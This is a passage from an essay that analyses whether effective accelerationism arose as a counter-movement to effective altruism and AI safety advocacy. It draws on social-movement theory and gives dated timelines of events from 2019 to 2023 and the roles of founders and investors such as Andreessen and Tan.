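E/acc could still have been a reaction to a movement it resembled, since people often define themselves against those closest to them. Opposing movements can also sound alike. Simin Fadaee, in Derichs and Fennert's collection, points out that feminists and their opponents may both claim to respect women's rights. Verdon's habit of calling e/acc a kind of "altruism" would therefore be expected of a counter-movement as well as of a related movement.

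Fadaee also cites the sociologist Nancy Whittier, who distinguishes counter-movements from spin-offs. Men's rights groups, for example, were a counter-movement rather than a spin-off because they formed in response to feminism but got no support from feminists. E/acc resembles them in this respect. It borrowed effective altruism's name, but there is no sign that it started with effective altruists' money or organizations.

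Torres's history complicates the question of who was reacting to whom. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the stated mission of accelerating AI development, and he came to fear the technology afterward. Part of the safety field therefore grew out of doubts about acceleration, and the founders of e/acc revived a position that their best-known opponent had abandoned. *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of research on counter-movements, notes that sociologists prefer the term "opposing movements" once a conflict has gone on for long enough. But the feud between e/acc and effective altruism was new in 2022, so it still makes sense to ask who started it.

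### What the dates rule out

Swarthy named the movement on 31 May 2022. Several of the events that people associate with the argument over AI came later:

| Event | Date | Distance from the naming |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's paper | November 2019 | Two and a half years before |
| FTX Future Fund launches | 28 February 2022 | Three months before |
| Yudkowsky's "die with dignity" essay | 1 April 2022 | Two months before |
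| Flynn loses in Oregon | 17 May 2022 | Two weeks before |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Six months after |
| Open letter asking for a pause | 22 March 2023 | Nearly ten months after |
| Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | A year after |

ChatGPT and the two public statements came too late to have caused the founding, but the earlier events could have. In the spring of 2022 effective altruists had more money and political ambition than ever, which made them a large and topical target for a group that wanted to tease them. Yudkowsky's essay also fits Jezos's complaint about friends who despaired after reading too much of LessWrong or "yud", his nickname for Yudkowsky. But Jezos did not mention the essay, and the *Notes* do not mention Flynn, so both connections are guesses.

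The open letters also explain less of the growth than one might expect, because the movement was already growing before the pause letter. The posts that Know Your Meme collected were drawing many more likes by the end of January 2023, and the founders held their Spaces with Andreessen and Grimes in the first half of March. ChatGPT's release fits the first surge much better.

ChatGPT interested more people in AI, but as Asparouhova notes, it also turned a little-known subculture of people worried about AI into a public face of the controversy. The movement's new supporters may have joined because they liked the technology or because they disliked its critics, and it isn't possible to tell which from the dates.

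### Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions, applied twice

Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions for a counter-movement were that the original movement shows signs of success, that it threatens some people's interests, and that its opponents have allies available. Vidomus adds that a threat provokes more opposition when people think it affects something broad, such as the family, prosperity or freedom, than when it concerns one stretch of forest. Elites may support a counter-movement if they think it can reverse the trend, though some opposition takes another form, such as a pressure group.

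| Condition | May 2022 | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates show signs of success | A great deal of money, but a lost election and no major law | A presidential order, Senate hearings and wide press coverage |
| Their goals threaten someone's interests | Few rules to fear, though some engineers expected them | Reporting rules for the largest models, and talk of licenses |
| The opposition has powerful allies | None known | Andreessen, Tan and other investors |

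In May 2022, the first two conditions held only weakly and the third did not hold. Anyone relying on the scheme would not have predicted a counter-movement, and strictly speaking there was none yet, because four Twitter accounts and a newsletter were less organization than Fadaee requires.

The scheme still allows for a smaller-scale reaction. Its conditions concern movements that need money, staff and access to officials, whereas a joke on Twitter requires none of these. In a 1998 study described by Vidomus, Peckham found that the state could hardly arbitrate a conflict that took place mainly on the internet, so each side had to win over ordinary users instead. The founders of e/acc could win users over without a patron.

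Whittier thinks the origins of counter-movements are "largely interpretive", meaning that they depend mostly on how opponents read a movement's progress. Bayeslord fits this view, because he was reacting to his belief that the chance of Bostrom's kind of world was "increasing too fast" rather than to a law.

By late 2023 all three conditions held, and safety advocates had won about enough to be likely to provoke resistance, but not so much that opponents would give up. Vidomus reports general agreement that a crushing victory keeps the losers from acting because they see no hope of reversing it. President Biden's order clearly helped people who wanted rules on AI, but the next president could revoke it, and Congress had passed no comparable law. Opponents therefore had a reason to organize and a realistic chance of winning. Andreessen and the founders also presented the dispute as being about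 freedom and growth, which concern many more people than the reporting threshold for large models.

### Founders, followers and investors

The claim that effective accelerationism formed mainly in reaction to safety advocacy is mostly right about its founding. The founders took their name, their teasing tone and much of their idea of the enemy from their quarrel with effective altruists, as texts from the first weeks confirm. Their other ideas came from elsewhere, chiefly Nick Land, physics and free-market economics. Verdon was also starting a company, Extropic, based on the same thermodynamics, and he would probably have founded it without effective altruism. The group might well have gone on talking at 3 a.m. about the future of civilization too, but it is harder to see what would have turned those conversations into a movement with a name.

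ChatGPT contributed more to e/acc's growth in early 2023 than safety advocates did. Like the opposition to abortion before *Roe v. Wade*, e/acc was small before an event enlarged it, but that event was a product launch rather than a victory for the other side. It is more plausible that e/acc grew in reaction to safety advocacy later in 2023, when safety advocates were winning attention in Washington. Counting new "e/acc" tags in the weeks after each product launch and each open letter would be a good test, but no such count is known.

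Asparouhova is probably right that the older backlash made people receptive, though some of her examples are less convincing than they look. She mentions co-founders of Notion and Intercom, but both companies were selling AI features by 2023, so neither was far removed from the argument over AI.

Among prominent investors, Andreessen is the clearest case of a reaction. He had already defended technology for years, but alarm in Washington about AI prompted his June 2023 essay, and he had added the "e/acc" tag to his profile by September. White's commercial explanation is compatible with this one, because rules on AI threatened both Andreessen's beliefs and his investments. Safety advocates were only some of the people he was reacting to, as his list of enemies that October showed.

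Garry Tan came to the e/acc label through San Francisco politics rather than the debate over AI safety. Before e/acc became popular, he had helped organize campaigns to recall city officials and supported the launch of GrowSF, a political committee that works on homelessness and public safety. He may have used the label to express impatience with people who stood in the way of building anything, including those who worried about AI.
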